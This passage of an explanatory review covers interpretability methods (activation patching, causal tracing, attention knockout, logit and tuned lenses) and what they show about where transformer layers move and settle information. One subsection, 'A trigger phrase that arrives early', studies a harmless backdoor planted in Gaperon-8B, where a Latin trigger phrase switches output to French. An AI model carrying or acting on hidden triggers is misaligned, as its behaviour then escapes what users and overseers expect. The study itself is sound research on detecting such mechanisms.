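where h′ is the vector from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The output is therefore x. The signal passes through the third unit. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero.

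Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for an input of 5, although neither of the patched units contributed to the output before. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second, giving a hidden vector that no input to this network produces.

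Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They trained a direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward sublayer so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped. Their score is 100 percent when the logit difference falls to zero, so the invented Italy patch would score 131 percent. Patching all the hidden units scored −8 percent, meaning the model did slightly better at the original task. Patching along the trained direction scored 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the sublayer's output matrix maps to zero, the score dropped to 13.5 percent.

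Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a normal consequence of networks spreading information over many units. To show that the removal test is unreliable, they apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With that correction, the output is 5 again. It is also 5 for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the toy example does not settle the argument.

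Wu and colleagues' criticism of the metric is stronger. The patch that scored 46.7 percent changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three contributions of this size would change the prediction. The logit difference on this task averages about 3.5, so a fall of nearly half is not negligible, but it is weak evidence that the sublayer can be made to control the answer.

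The two papers' results agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues trained directions at several points around layer 8, counting from zero. Patching at the last position changed the prediction as intended in about 11 percent of cases for the layer's input, 48 percent for its attention output and 69 percent for its final state, so attention in this layer supplies most of the signal. No single head in the layer was sufficient, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20 percent. Makelov and colleagues also found that a direction in the residual stream passed their tests. When testing a claim about a layer, it is sensible to compare any patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component, because a large effect from the first needs explaining if the second has no effect.

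### Information that is decodable but has little effect

Researchers have combined patching with probes to compare the layers where information is readable with the layers where it affects the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of a conversation partner. They had the model play both speakers in 28 dialogues about research projects, at levels from high-school student to professor, without the speakers ever stating their level. A linear probe on the state at the last position before the model's next turn identified the partner's level with 79 percent accuracy at layer 8 of 80, where chance was 25 percent. By layer 40, accuracy was near chance.

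For 48 pairs of dialogues, researchers replaced the last position's state at a given layer with the one from the paired dialogue and measured the effect with a probe at the last layer. Patching transferred 1 percent of the difference between the dialogues at layer 8, 86 percent at layer 36, and more than 90 percent from layer 40 onward. They concluded that the model represents expertise early but starts to act on it only around the middle of the network.

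The architecture guarantees that a patch at the last position takes full effect by the final layer, so the only finding here is the depth at which the effect rises. The effect at layer 8 could be weak because the patch leaves the states of the whole preceding dialogue unchanged, and later layers can bring information about the original partner back to the last position. Early-layer representations of expertise at those other positions may matter a great deal, but the experiment did not test this.

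It is also unclear whether the measured effect concerns expertise. The probe that measures it is at the last layer, where the partner's level of expertise was barely decodable. The paired dialogues also differ in many other ways, and the probe may be tracking some of those differences.

Most importantly, the patches barely changed the output. Okamoto and Sarti report in an appendix that the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched next-token distributions was around 10⁻⁸, which means that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.007 percentage points. They set this measure aside as too small to interpret and emphasise that late patches replaced about a third of the five most probable tokens. Both figures can be correct only if those tokens were almost tied or had minute probabilities, for instance because one token had nearly all the probability. The experiment gives some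 evidence about when the last position's state becomes hard to overwrite, but almost none that the partner's expertise determines the next token.

The layer where information is easiest to decode can also come after the layers where it most influences the output. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen3-4B chooses between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Probes for this preference were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2 percent). But adding a vector for long-term preference worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it made long-term answers up to 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, and its effect dropped sharply from layer 23. Vectors of the same length may have less influence in later layers because states tend to grow with depth, so the gap of a few layers should not be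 over-interpreted.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) offers better evidence of information that a model underuses. Peng and Nuchged tested four models that take speech as input and answer in text. The recordings had matched words, so only the tone of voice distinguished a question from a statement or a happy speaker from a sad one. For each model and task, they compared the answers to the audio with answers to a bare transcript and to a transcript that described the tone. In seven of eleven model-task combinations, the logit lens could read the right category from a late state, but the audio helped the model less than the written description did. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, answered "statement" to every recording unless the tone was spelled out, although a linear probe perfectly separated its states for questions and statements.

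Peng and Nuchged then took the layer where the lens worked best and replaced its state at the answer position with one from a recording of the opposite category. On one collection of emotional speech, all sixteen average shifts went in the expected direction. In a further test, they added the average difference between the categories to the state, which raised the share of angry recordings that one model recognised from 37 to 100 percent. They caution that strong additions also produced false positives among recordings of the other category, so the edit pushes the model towards an answer rather than restoring its ability to tell the categories apart.

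The patched layers were close to the top, so the shifts would be expected if the model's outputs already differed between the categories. For DeSTA2.5-Audio on the emotional recordings, the chosen layer was the last of 32, where the patched output is the other recording's output. The shift therefore shows that tone already influenced the logits. "Ignored" is too strong a word in this case, because the information reached the output but often didn't affect it enough to change the answer.

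A misplaced threshold of this kind cannot explain all such gaps. In Laubrock's study, probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers often gave more support for "AI" to human texts than to AI texts. Moving the threshold would not change that order. Several of the models without post-training also failed to use the truth of negated statements, although probes could decode it almost perfectly. Post-training corrected their answers, and by the middle layers, patching the positions after the statement was enough to transfer this correction between versions of a model.

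## At which layers does the last position take in the prompt?

Attention can bring information from the rest of the prompt to the last position in every layer, but experiments on trained models suggest that most of the transfer happens in a limited range of layers, which depends on the information needed. In one 32-layer model, a planted trigger phrase reached the last position within the first quarter of the layers. In another, the numbers for a sum reached it about halfway through. Facts about a named subject tend to arrive in the middle and upper layers.

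### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in the restoring direction. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely, and then restored a single state from the clean run. P is the probability of the right answer:

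```
total effect    = P(clean) - P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) - P(corrupted)
```

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the last position also had strong effects. Meng and colleagues called this late site unsurprising, and the architecture does guarantee it. They discovered the early site, in the middle layers at the subject's last token.

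They then restored the outputs of one type of sublayer at a time. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6, whereas attention mattered more at the last position. They also restored a state at the subject's last token while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. This eliminated the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. The states in the lowest layers evidently affect the output through the feed-forward sublayers of the middle layers.

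From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward sublayers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the last position. The results fit this account, but tracing tests only whether a state is enough to bring the answer back. It doesn't show in which layers the information leaves the subject. The middle-layer peak also depends partly on the noise, since Zhang and Nanda could barely see it in the same model when they used matched prompts. (Whether tracing shows where to edit a fact is a separate question.)

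Newer models have the same two sites, but researchers disagree about which sublayers produce the early one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including two that fill in masked tokens and attend in both directions. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, produced mainly by feed-forward sublayers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention sublayers contribute more at that position, and argues that the usual tracing method doesn't suppress attention enough to measure its role. The 2026 paper also found an early attention contribution in Qwen, but ranked it second to the feed-forward contribution.

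### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly at which layers information moves to the last position. It used attention knockout, which sets the last position's attention scores for chosen tokens to minus infinity in chosen layers, giving those tokens a weight of zero. When the tokens are those of the prompt's subject, their states stay intact, but the last position cannot attend to them in those layers. If the probability of the model's original answer falls, the blocked connection was carrying information that contributed to that answer.

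"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. It blocked the last position's attention to parts of the prompt, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may already have passed in the layer before. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, such as "is owned by" in "Beats Music is owned by", lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in lower layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards. The same order appeared when the prompt mentioned the relation before the subject.

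Nine layers are nearly a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so the method gives only a rough location. Information can also still reach the last position indirectly, because "owned" can attend to "Beats Music" and pass it on. Blocking attention to one token also raises the attention weights on all the others, since the weights must still sum to one. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first token, which is usually the attention sink, so some of the damage may come from blocking attention to the sink.

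Geva and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each sublayer's output at the last position to see what information arrives there. For 68 percent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top token of at least one attention output, compared with 31 percent for feed-forward outputs. In the subject's state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. If the logit lens is accurate here, attention selects the requested property from the many that the subject's state contains, rather than just copying a finished answer.

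The subject's information may move later than the relation's because a subject apparently needs many layers of processing before its state is useful to the last position, while a relation needs few. As the state at the subject's last token passes through the layers, its top 50 tokens under the lens include more and more words related to the subject, until they make up almost half. Cancelling ten early feed-forward sublayers at that position cut this share by about 88 percent. When the researchers gave the attention sublayers versions of the subject's states from earlier layers, attention promoted the answer up to 50 percent less often. Using earlier states for the other tokens caused a smaller drop, and those tokens needed only one layer of processing to have most of their effect.

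In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found a longer route in models that answer questions about videos. In a 7-billion-parameter model, information passed from the video tokens to the question in the early to middle layers, and from the question to the last position in the middle to late layers. They also blocked nine layers at a time, because they had found that information could get around a narrower block.

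### Erasing, freezing and swapping earlier states

Another way to find the layer by which the last position has taken in the information it uses from the prompt is to corrupt the earlier positions from some layer onward and check whether the answer changes. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this in four 32-layer models. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B named the capitals of 194 countries, answered 1,000 questions about SQuAD passages, and summarised 100 news articles. Llemma 7B, a model tuned for mathematics, added and subtracted single digits.

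Besides the swap of "Italy" for "France", the experiments used three manipulations. Noise replaces the earlier positions' states with random vectors or shuffles their entries. Freezing keeps the earlier positions' states as they are after a chosen layer, and every higher layer uses them in place of updated ones. Attention skipping omits the attention sublayers in all layers above a chosen one.

Freezing is milder than noise because it keeps the information. If the earlier positions are frozen after layer 16, the state at "Italy" still encodes the country, and layer 20 can still compute keys and values from it and bring the country to the last position. "Italy" misses only the processing it would have received above layer 16, whereas a random vector also removes the country itself. A correct answer after freezing therefore shows only that the earlier positions have had enough processing. To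 show that the last position no longer needs them, the answer must stay correct after noise.

The table gives the layer from which each manipulation stopped lowering the score.

| Task and model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | about 15 | about 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | only in the top tenth of the layers |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | no layer |
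| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | no layer |

For the capitals, the two columns suggest that "Italy" needs no further processing after about layer 15, but the last position may still take in information from it for another five to ten layers. The models usually got almost every capital wrong below a critical layer, and accuracy rose steeply just above it.

The swap gave a similar depth. It changed the answer when made below roughly the top third of the layers, but not when made within that third. This alone doesn't show that the last position already had the country, because other tokens after "Italy" might have held it. But the models still named the capital when noise removed the content of all earlier positions at once, starting at a similar depth, so the country must have reached the last position by then.

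SQuAD was harder for the models under these manipulations, perhaps because the answer is taken from the passage and each new word may require going back to it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 2 did the same task without trouble when the manipulations started at layer 27. It is unclear why Mistral needed updated states almost to the top. On the news summaries, Yi tolerated every manipulation in its top layers, while Llama 2 tolerated freezing from layer 20 but lost quality under noise. Mistral's summaries were slightly worse than normal after freezing and much worse after noise.

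Arithmetic is the biggest exception. Noise hurt Llemma at almost every layer, and skipping attention reduced it to guessing no matter where the skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention at every layer because every token in a sum matters. However, noise in the top tenth of the layers did no harm, so those layers don't need the content of earlier positions. Skipping attention there must therefore do harm by removing something else. It also removes what a position takes from itself and from the attention sink, and later layers may depend on that.

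The noise experiments have a related weakness, because they also replace the first token's state. Heads that normally attend to that token, whose value vector is short, may then bring random content to the last position. Correct answers under noise are still strong evidence that the transfer is complete, but wrong answers could come from either missing information or the noise itself.

### Sums computed at the last position

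Later work on arithmetic avoided this problem and reached a different result. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between positions that still lets Llama 3 8B solve problems like "42 + 20 + 15 =". Removing attention to the first token ruined the model's performance, so they always left that connection in place.

The first step stopped positions from exchanging information about the particular problem in the lower layers. It replaced each state after a chosen layer with its average over many problems that had the same token at that position but random numbers elsewhere. In a problem that begins with 42, the averaged state at "42" contains the information that the token is 42 and that the problem is a sum of three numbers, but no information about the other two numbers. The second step let only the last position attend to other tokens, and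 only for a few layers. After those layers, it could attend only to itself and the first token.

In Llama 3 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the averaging barely reduced accuracy when it covered layers 0 to 14, but accuracy collapsed when it also covered layer 15. After layer 14, the last position needed access to the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5 percent of the three-number additions it normally gets right. The right answer first appeared clearly under the logit lens around layer 24, so most of the computation after the transfer takes place at the last position.

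The restricted model's success shows that two layers of transfer are sufficient, but the normal model might rely on others. To test this, Mamidanna and colleagues left the model unrestricted and blocked the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every type of problem, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. In the restricted model, accuracy on three-number additions stayed at 95.5 percent even after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers. Three of the most important remaining heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

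This result makes it less likely that arithmetic in general requires attention up to the last layer. The two studies used different models, and Llemma solved only about half of the harder problems to begin with. They also treated the first token differently, which could account for much of the disagreement. Both studies found that the source positions are ready about halfway up, at layer 16 in Llemma under freezing and layer 15 in Llama 3.

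The window isn't this narrow for every model or wording. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, which are older and much worse at arithmetic, the transfer had to start earlier and last seven or eight layers, and the restricted models kept only 44 to 79 percent of the correct answers. In Llama 3, the same two layers were enough for "The sum of A and B is", but the restricted model failed almost completely when the same sum was written as a story about cookies or a short Python program. The full model solved nearly all of these. The tokens of a story probably have to exchange information with each other before the last position can use them.

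### A trigger phrase that arrives early

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* describes a much earlier transfer in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. A specific three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The phrase is nine tokens long and comes at the end of the prompt, so its final token is in the last position.

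The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, then restored the last position's original state one layer at a time. They measured how much of the logit difference between French and English words this recovered. Most of the recovery occurred between layers 3 and 7, counting from zero, so the last position seems to have received the information about the trigger by layer 7. No single head accounted for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. The transfer is therefore much more spread out than in Llama 3's arithmetic.

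The exact starting layer depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. Restoring the state at layer 3 recovered 1 percent of the effect when they used noise and 47 percent when they replaced the trigger with common English words. They attribute the difference to the noise also disrupting the heads in the following layers. From layer 7 upward, the two methods' results differed by no more than about 3 percentage points.

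In a knockout experiment, the researchers removed the trigger positions' keys and values in selected layers. Removing them only in the late layers had no effect, as expected. As the researchers extended the removal to earlier layers, the French signal weakened gradually until layer 17, and layers 0 and 17 were the two critical ones. This is hard to reconcile with the patching result, in which the last position's state after layer 7 was largely sufficient while the other trigger positions held only noise. One possible reason is that the last position is itself a trigger position, so the knockout may have removed its own keys and values too. The researchers say layer 17's role is unclear and its contribution varied a lot between prompts.

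They also did the reverse experiment, putting a corrupted last-position state into an otherwise intact run. This removed the French signal at every layer, and they conclude that the trigger has no parallel route through other positions. The test is weak in the lowest layers, because corrupting the last position also destroys one of the trigger's nine tokens. It is more informative in the middle layers, where the signal did not return even though the other eight tokens were intact and later layers could have retrieved the trigger again. Some caution is still necessary, because corrupting the last position also made the model's output less coherent in general.

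Between layers 17 and 26, linear probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences classified the last state as English, even though corrupting that state stopped the model from switching to French. The last position carried the trigger in a form that the probes did not detect. A search for the first layer where "French" can be decoded at the last position would have placed the transfer more than 20 layers too late.

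### Rhymes and the end of a line

A model may not need to move information to the last position of the prompt if that information matters only for a later word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a line break. The models then wrote a second line, which should end with a rhyme. The line break is the last position of the prompt, but the rhyming word comes about eight tokens later. A model could store the rhyme at the line break before starting the second line, or it could leave the information at "fright" and retrieve it from there at each new token.

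To distinguish these possibilities, Ma and Rui patched in states from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear". They counted how many of the new second lines rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching all layers at one position for the smallest and largest model in each family and the second-largest Gemma model.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
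|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In 13 of the 14 models, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7 percent of cases. Patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme more often in larger models, probably in part because very small models often fail to rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B stored a usable rhyme at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched its 62 layers one at a time, the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30 while the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63 percent at layer 33.

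They traced this transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95 percent of their attention on the rhyme word. Path patching through all five heads changed the rhyme in 57 percent of cases, while patching through randomly chosen heads had no effect. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed all five.

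Size alone doesn't explain the transfer, because the much larger Llama model did not show it. The presence of the information doesn't explain it either. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a linear probe could predict the rhyme well from the line break, and clearly better than from the first word of the second line, yet patching the line-break position did almost nothing. The results rest on only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the percentages are rough. The contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large to be sampling error, but it may not extend to tasks other than rhyme.

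### Two-hop questions

The layer at which a model retrieves a fact matters more when the model needs that fact to retrieve another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. If it retrieves John Lennon only in a high layer, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may be lower down, and information cannot move from a higher layer to a lower one.

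Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared the full questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

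They used Patchscopes, which copies a state into another prompt that leads the model to describe it. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared, on average, at layer 8.9 at "Imagine", and the final answer at layer 13.5 at the last position. To check that information moved between these positions, they blocked the last position's attention to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and looked for the bridge entity at the last position. At least one of their tests detected a transfer, mostly in the middle layers, in 71 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and group.

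If late retrieval causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear later when the model gets the question wrong. In Llama 3 8B it did, at layer 11.9 on average, compared with 8.9 when the model answered correctly. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. These averages cover only the 41 to 78 percent of cases in which Patchscopes found the entity.

For a more direct test, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They ran the model on a question, saved the state at one position after a high layer, and reran the question with that state inserted at the same position in a lower layer. Moving a state from layer 20 to layer 8, for example, gives it a second pass through layers 9 to 20. For 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had originally answered incorrectly, at least one such move produced the right answer. At the last position, the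 most successful moves took states from high layers and inserted them into low ones.

This supports the idea that the model has the necessary knowledge but reaches the bridge entity too late to use it. The success rate is hard to interpret, though, because it counts a question as solved if any combination of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations of a source layer and a lower target layer, so some disturbances may produce the right answer by chance. The same rule applies to questions the model already answered correctly, so their score of 100 percent does not show that back-patching is harmless. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

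A fairer test uses the same layers for every question, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) did with 3,000 questions about images. Back-patching raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.2 percent in Qwen2-7B-VL, from 62.2 to 66.2 in Pixtral-12B, and from 65.7 to 70.3 in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers chose the best of several settings, which may exaggerate the gains a little. The gains are still much smaller than the 32 to 66 percent from choosing layers separately for each question, though the tasks differ. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also studied questions about images, and compared back-patching with another method and with patches at random positions. A random baseline like this would help show how many of the successes on two-hop questions were luck.

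Researchers also disagree about whether models solve two-hop questions in two successive steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports that view for the model it studied. With the logit lens, the bridge entity was clearly visible by layer 5, and the final answer began to rise only after that, at a later position. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer often becomes decodable at the last position before the intermediate answers do, and more often as the number of steps grows. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject.

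Biran and colleagues' own averages are weak evidence of the same thing. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 30.7 on average, and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. These averages come from partly different questions, and Patchscopes may itself carry out the second step while describing a state, but they still fit poorly with a simple account in which the last position first receives "John Lennon" and then looks up his wife. The model may sometimes retrieve the answer through a more direct association between the song and Yoko Ono, despite the filtering.

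The arithmetic results are also evidence against successive steps. In "42 + 20 + 15", a model could compute 62 at the second number and pass that sum on. The restricted version of Llama 3 could not do this, because the second number had no access to the first, yet it still got nearly all the sums right. The intermediate sum is evidently not necessary, though the unrestricted model may compute it anyway.

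*Back Attention* (2025) adds a second stage after the normal run, in which a lower layer can attend to states from higher layers. A one-layer transformer with this stage learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer and had only 57 percent as many parameters as a two-layer model. Biran and colleagues expect that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps, would improve accuracy far more than back-patching. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the prompt and has its own columns in the grid, starting from the embeddings, so every layer can use it to find his wife.

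## At which layer is the next token settled?

Once the last position has taken in the relevant parts of the prompt, the model still has to turn them into one token. A layer settles the next token if the layers above it no longer change which token wins. Researchers measure this in three ways, which can give different layers for the same prompt:

```
first lead   = lowest layer at which the model's final token tops the readout
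lasting lead = lowest layer from which that token stays on top until the end
transfer     = lowest layer at which replacing the last position's state with
               the state from another run produces the other run's answer
```

The table gives invented results for an eight-layer model and the prompt "The capital of Italy is". The patch replaces the state at "is" with the one from the run on France.

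| After layer | Top token in the readout | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" | "Rome" |
| 2 | "the" | "Rome" |
| 3 | "Rome" | "Rome" |
| 4 | "a" | "Rome" |
| 5 | "a" | "Rome" |
| 6 | "located" | "Paris" |
| 7 | "Rome" | "Paris" |
| 8 | "Rome" | "Paris" |

"Rome" first leads at layer 3, transfer occurs at layer 6, and "Rome" takes a lasting lead at layer 7. The lead at layer 3 may be a coincidence. If the last position has not yet received the country at layer 3, the readout in the France run would also show "Rome" there.

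The first lead can't come after the lasting lead, but transfer can come before or after either. Transfer comes late if higher layers retrieve the country from "Italy" again and override the patch. Because both prompts ask for a capital, transfer can't show that it is already settled that the next token will be a city name rather than "a".

### Leads that do not last

A token can rank first in the readout at a middle layer without becoming the model's output. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, classification tasks with labelled examples in the prompt. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens gave the correct answer in about 100 percent of cases, whether or not the example labels were misleading. This fell to 0 percent by layer 14 with misleading labels, and to 49 percent in the control condition. Patching the five most influential layers together recovered 89 percent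 of the gap between the two conditions, but patching the best single layer recovered only 6.7 percent, so no single layer overrides the correct answer.

The number of layers between a token first topping the readout and staying there also depends on the prompt. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, tested questions that came with several documents, only one of which was relevant. In long prompts, the gap for the correct answer was much larger when the relevant document was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end.

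Different measures of preference can disagree by even more. In a preliminary analysis of 30 items, *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found that a preference between two answers began at a median layer of 4.5 according to a logit lens. It began at layer 11 by the paper's own measure of commitment, and at layer 15 by a version of that measure restricted to attention.

### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that models first guess common words and then refine the guess. They gave Wikipedia passages, cut off at random points, to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and used the tuned lens to find the top token after each layer.

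The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia, one of these ten was the top prediction for more than 75 percent of passages after the first layer, but for only about a third after the last. A token outside the thousand most common was the top prediction for about 10 percent of passages in the early layers and roughly four times as many after the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues measured refinement with a flip rate, the share of a layer's top tokens that differ from the final prediction. After Pythia's first layer, the flip rate was about 80 percent when the top token was one of the ten most common tokens, and close to 100 percent when it was outside the hundred most common.

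It is unclear whether the early guesses come from the model or from the lens. The tuned lens's fixed vector can favour common words, and should do so whenever a state has little information about the next token, whether or not the model itself favours them. Using the logit lens, which has no such vector, Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens ranked first in most early readouts. They attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early states.

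They offer three arguments that the tuned lens is not the cause. The first is that its average probability for each token was close to that of the model's final output. But a lens that ignored the state and always produced the average distribution would match exactly, and its top token would always be the same common word. They also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer. That doesn't follow, because the lens might favour them only where the state is uninformative.

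The third argument is stronger. When the lens for Pythia was retrained with the weight of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This suggests that the early states do favor the word, though the test covered only one token. The flip rate also suggests that early readouts aren't purely guesses. Common tokens that ranked first after the first layer were right about 20 percent of the time, which is probably more often than a constant guess of "the" would be, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text.

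### Function words and facts

Gupta and colleagues then grouped the final predictions by part of speech, with 100,000 passages for each category and model. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached the top at around layer 20. The order was similar for the layer from which the final prediction stayed top-ranked.

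The earlier result explains part of this difference. If the lens shows "the" by default, "the" will be on top early whenever it is also the final prediction, and it may stay there even if no layer has determined the prediction. The result is therefore better evidence that content words need many layers than that function words need only five.

The test of factual recall used prompts like "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer "New York City" has three tokens, and counted only correct answers. A single-token answer first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a longer answer became top-ranked at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average was layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

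The later tokens are easier because the model has the earlier ones in its prompt. After "New York", for example, it can predict "City" with little help from the mention of the Statue of Liberty. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer should take more layers than a complete one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Another possibility is that long answers are often rarer names, which tokenizers tend to split and which may be harder to recall. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens still appeared at earlier layers than the first, but long answers did not take more layers than short ones.

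Gupta and colleagues also ran tests they describe as early exiting, which normally means stopping the model at an intermediate layer and using its prediction there. They decoded each layer's top token with the tuned lens and counted how often it matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words, and much more likely for the last token of a multi-token fact than for the first. These tests measure how often stopping early would give the same token, but they can't independently confirm the original results because they use the same lens.

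### A patch between two tasks

Gupta and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with options A to D, and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". According to the tuned lens, the permitted answers became the top-ranked tokens in the first half of the network. The later layers then determined which answer ranked first. On MMLU, the leading option in Pythia kept changing, though the middle layers somewhat favored A. On the reviews, "positive" led on average until almost the last layer.

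They then took the state at the last position of a review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia was answering an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D when the patch was in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in the later layers.

Like every patch at the last position, this one shows the depth at which the answers change. Before that depth, later layers can still gather enough information from the MMLU question to replace the patched content. From that depth on, the last position's state determines which kind of answer the model gives. The experiment shows only that the answer's format transfers, since it didn't test whether the model would say "positive" only after a patch from a positive review.

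The tuned lens predicted the depth of the change well in three models. Gupta and colleagues estimated this depth as the earliest layer at which all the top tokens were permitted options, such as the four letters in the top four places. This estimate was too late for Llama 3 8B. Patching showed that the format had already transferred while the middle layers still ranked "neutral" highly on the reviews, although it wasn't an option, and sometimes ranked a lower-case letter highest on MMLU.

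### The order in which the top candidates settle

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after the top token takes a lasting lead, which they call a saturation event. They extended the definition to lower ranks, so the second-ranked token settles at the layer from which it stays in second place, and so on.

One study applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL. It included only cases in which the top-ranked token had settled within the first 85 percent of the network, so that enough layers remained to observe the lower-ranked tokens. On average, the top-ranked token settled first, then the second-ranked, and so on through the fifth. Agreement with this order was moderate, so many individual predictions departed from it.

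Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the model determines one token and then switches to determining the next. From a single hidden state, a simple classifier identified which of five tasks the model was supposedly performing with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance.

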